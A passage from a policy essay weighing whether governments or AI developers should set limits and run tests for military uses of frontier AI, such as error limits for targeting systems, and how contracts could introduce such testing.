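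A developer would find it harder to set a binding limit, because it lacks the footage to test a targeting system properly and has no authority to decide how many wrongful deaths a country should accept. It would also take a commercial risk, since the Washington ruling lets the Department of War exclude a supplier whose model refuses certain tasks.

Governments are better placed to set limits and run the decisive tests because they have the data and the legal authority, and can see how officers use a system. The main objection is that they would be judging themselves, and Hegseth's memo of January 2026 does not suggest much interest in strict limits. National rules also would not bind other countries, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* doubts that anyone could realistically enforce an arms-control agreement on such models today.

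The remaining option is to keep frameworks narrow, without thresholds for military uses. If such thresholds lacked good tests, they would rarely force a decision and might make readers doubt the other thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already describes the effectiveness of existing frameworks as uncertain.

Keeping each document narrow is reasonable only if another document covers the rest, and much of the work on AI governance also leaves out military uses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a major report with contributors from China, Europe and elsewhere, assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. It calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but does not examine them, because it focuses on civilian settings. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends thresholds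 set in advance and a way for people to take over or shut the system down, advice that would suit many military systems.

Governments and developers should probably divide the work. Governments should set the limits for targeting and similar uses, and rely on testers who do not answer to the commanders using the system. Developers should publish the results of unclassified tests, including for models they supply only to governments. Developers' capability thresholds can then stay narrow, because they no longer have to serve as military standards.

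Contracts could introduce some of this without new legislation. Apollo recommends that agencies include its tests in the success criteria of prototype agreements, the type of contract the Pentagon gave four developers in 2025. The Pentagon might accept an error limit more readily than a usage restriction, because it has argued that commanders need to know in advance whether a system will work.
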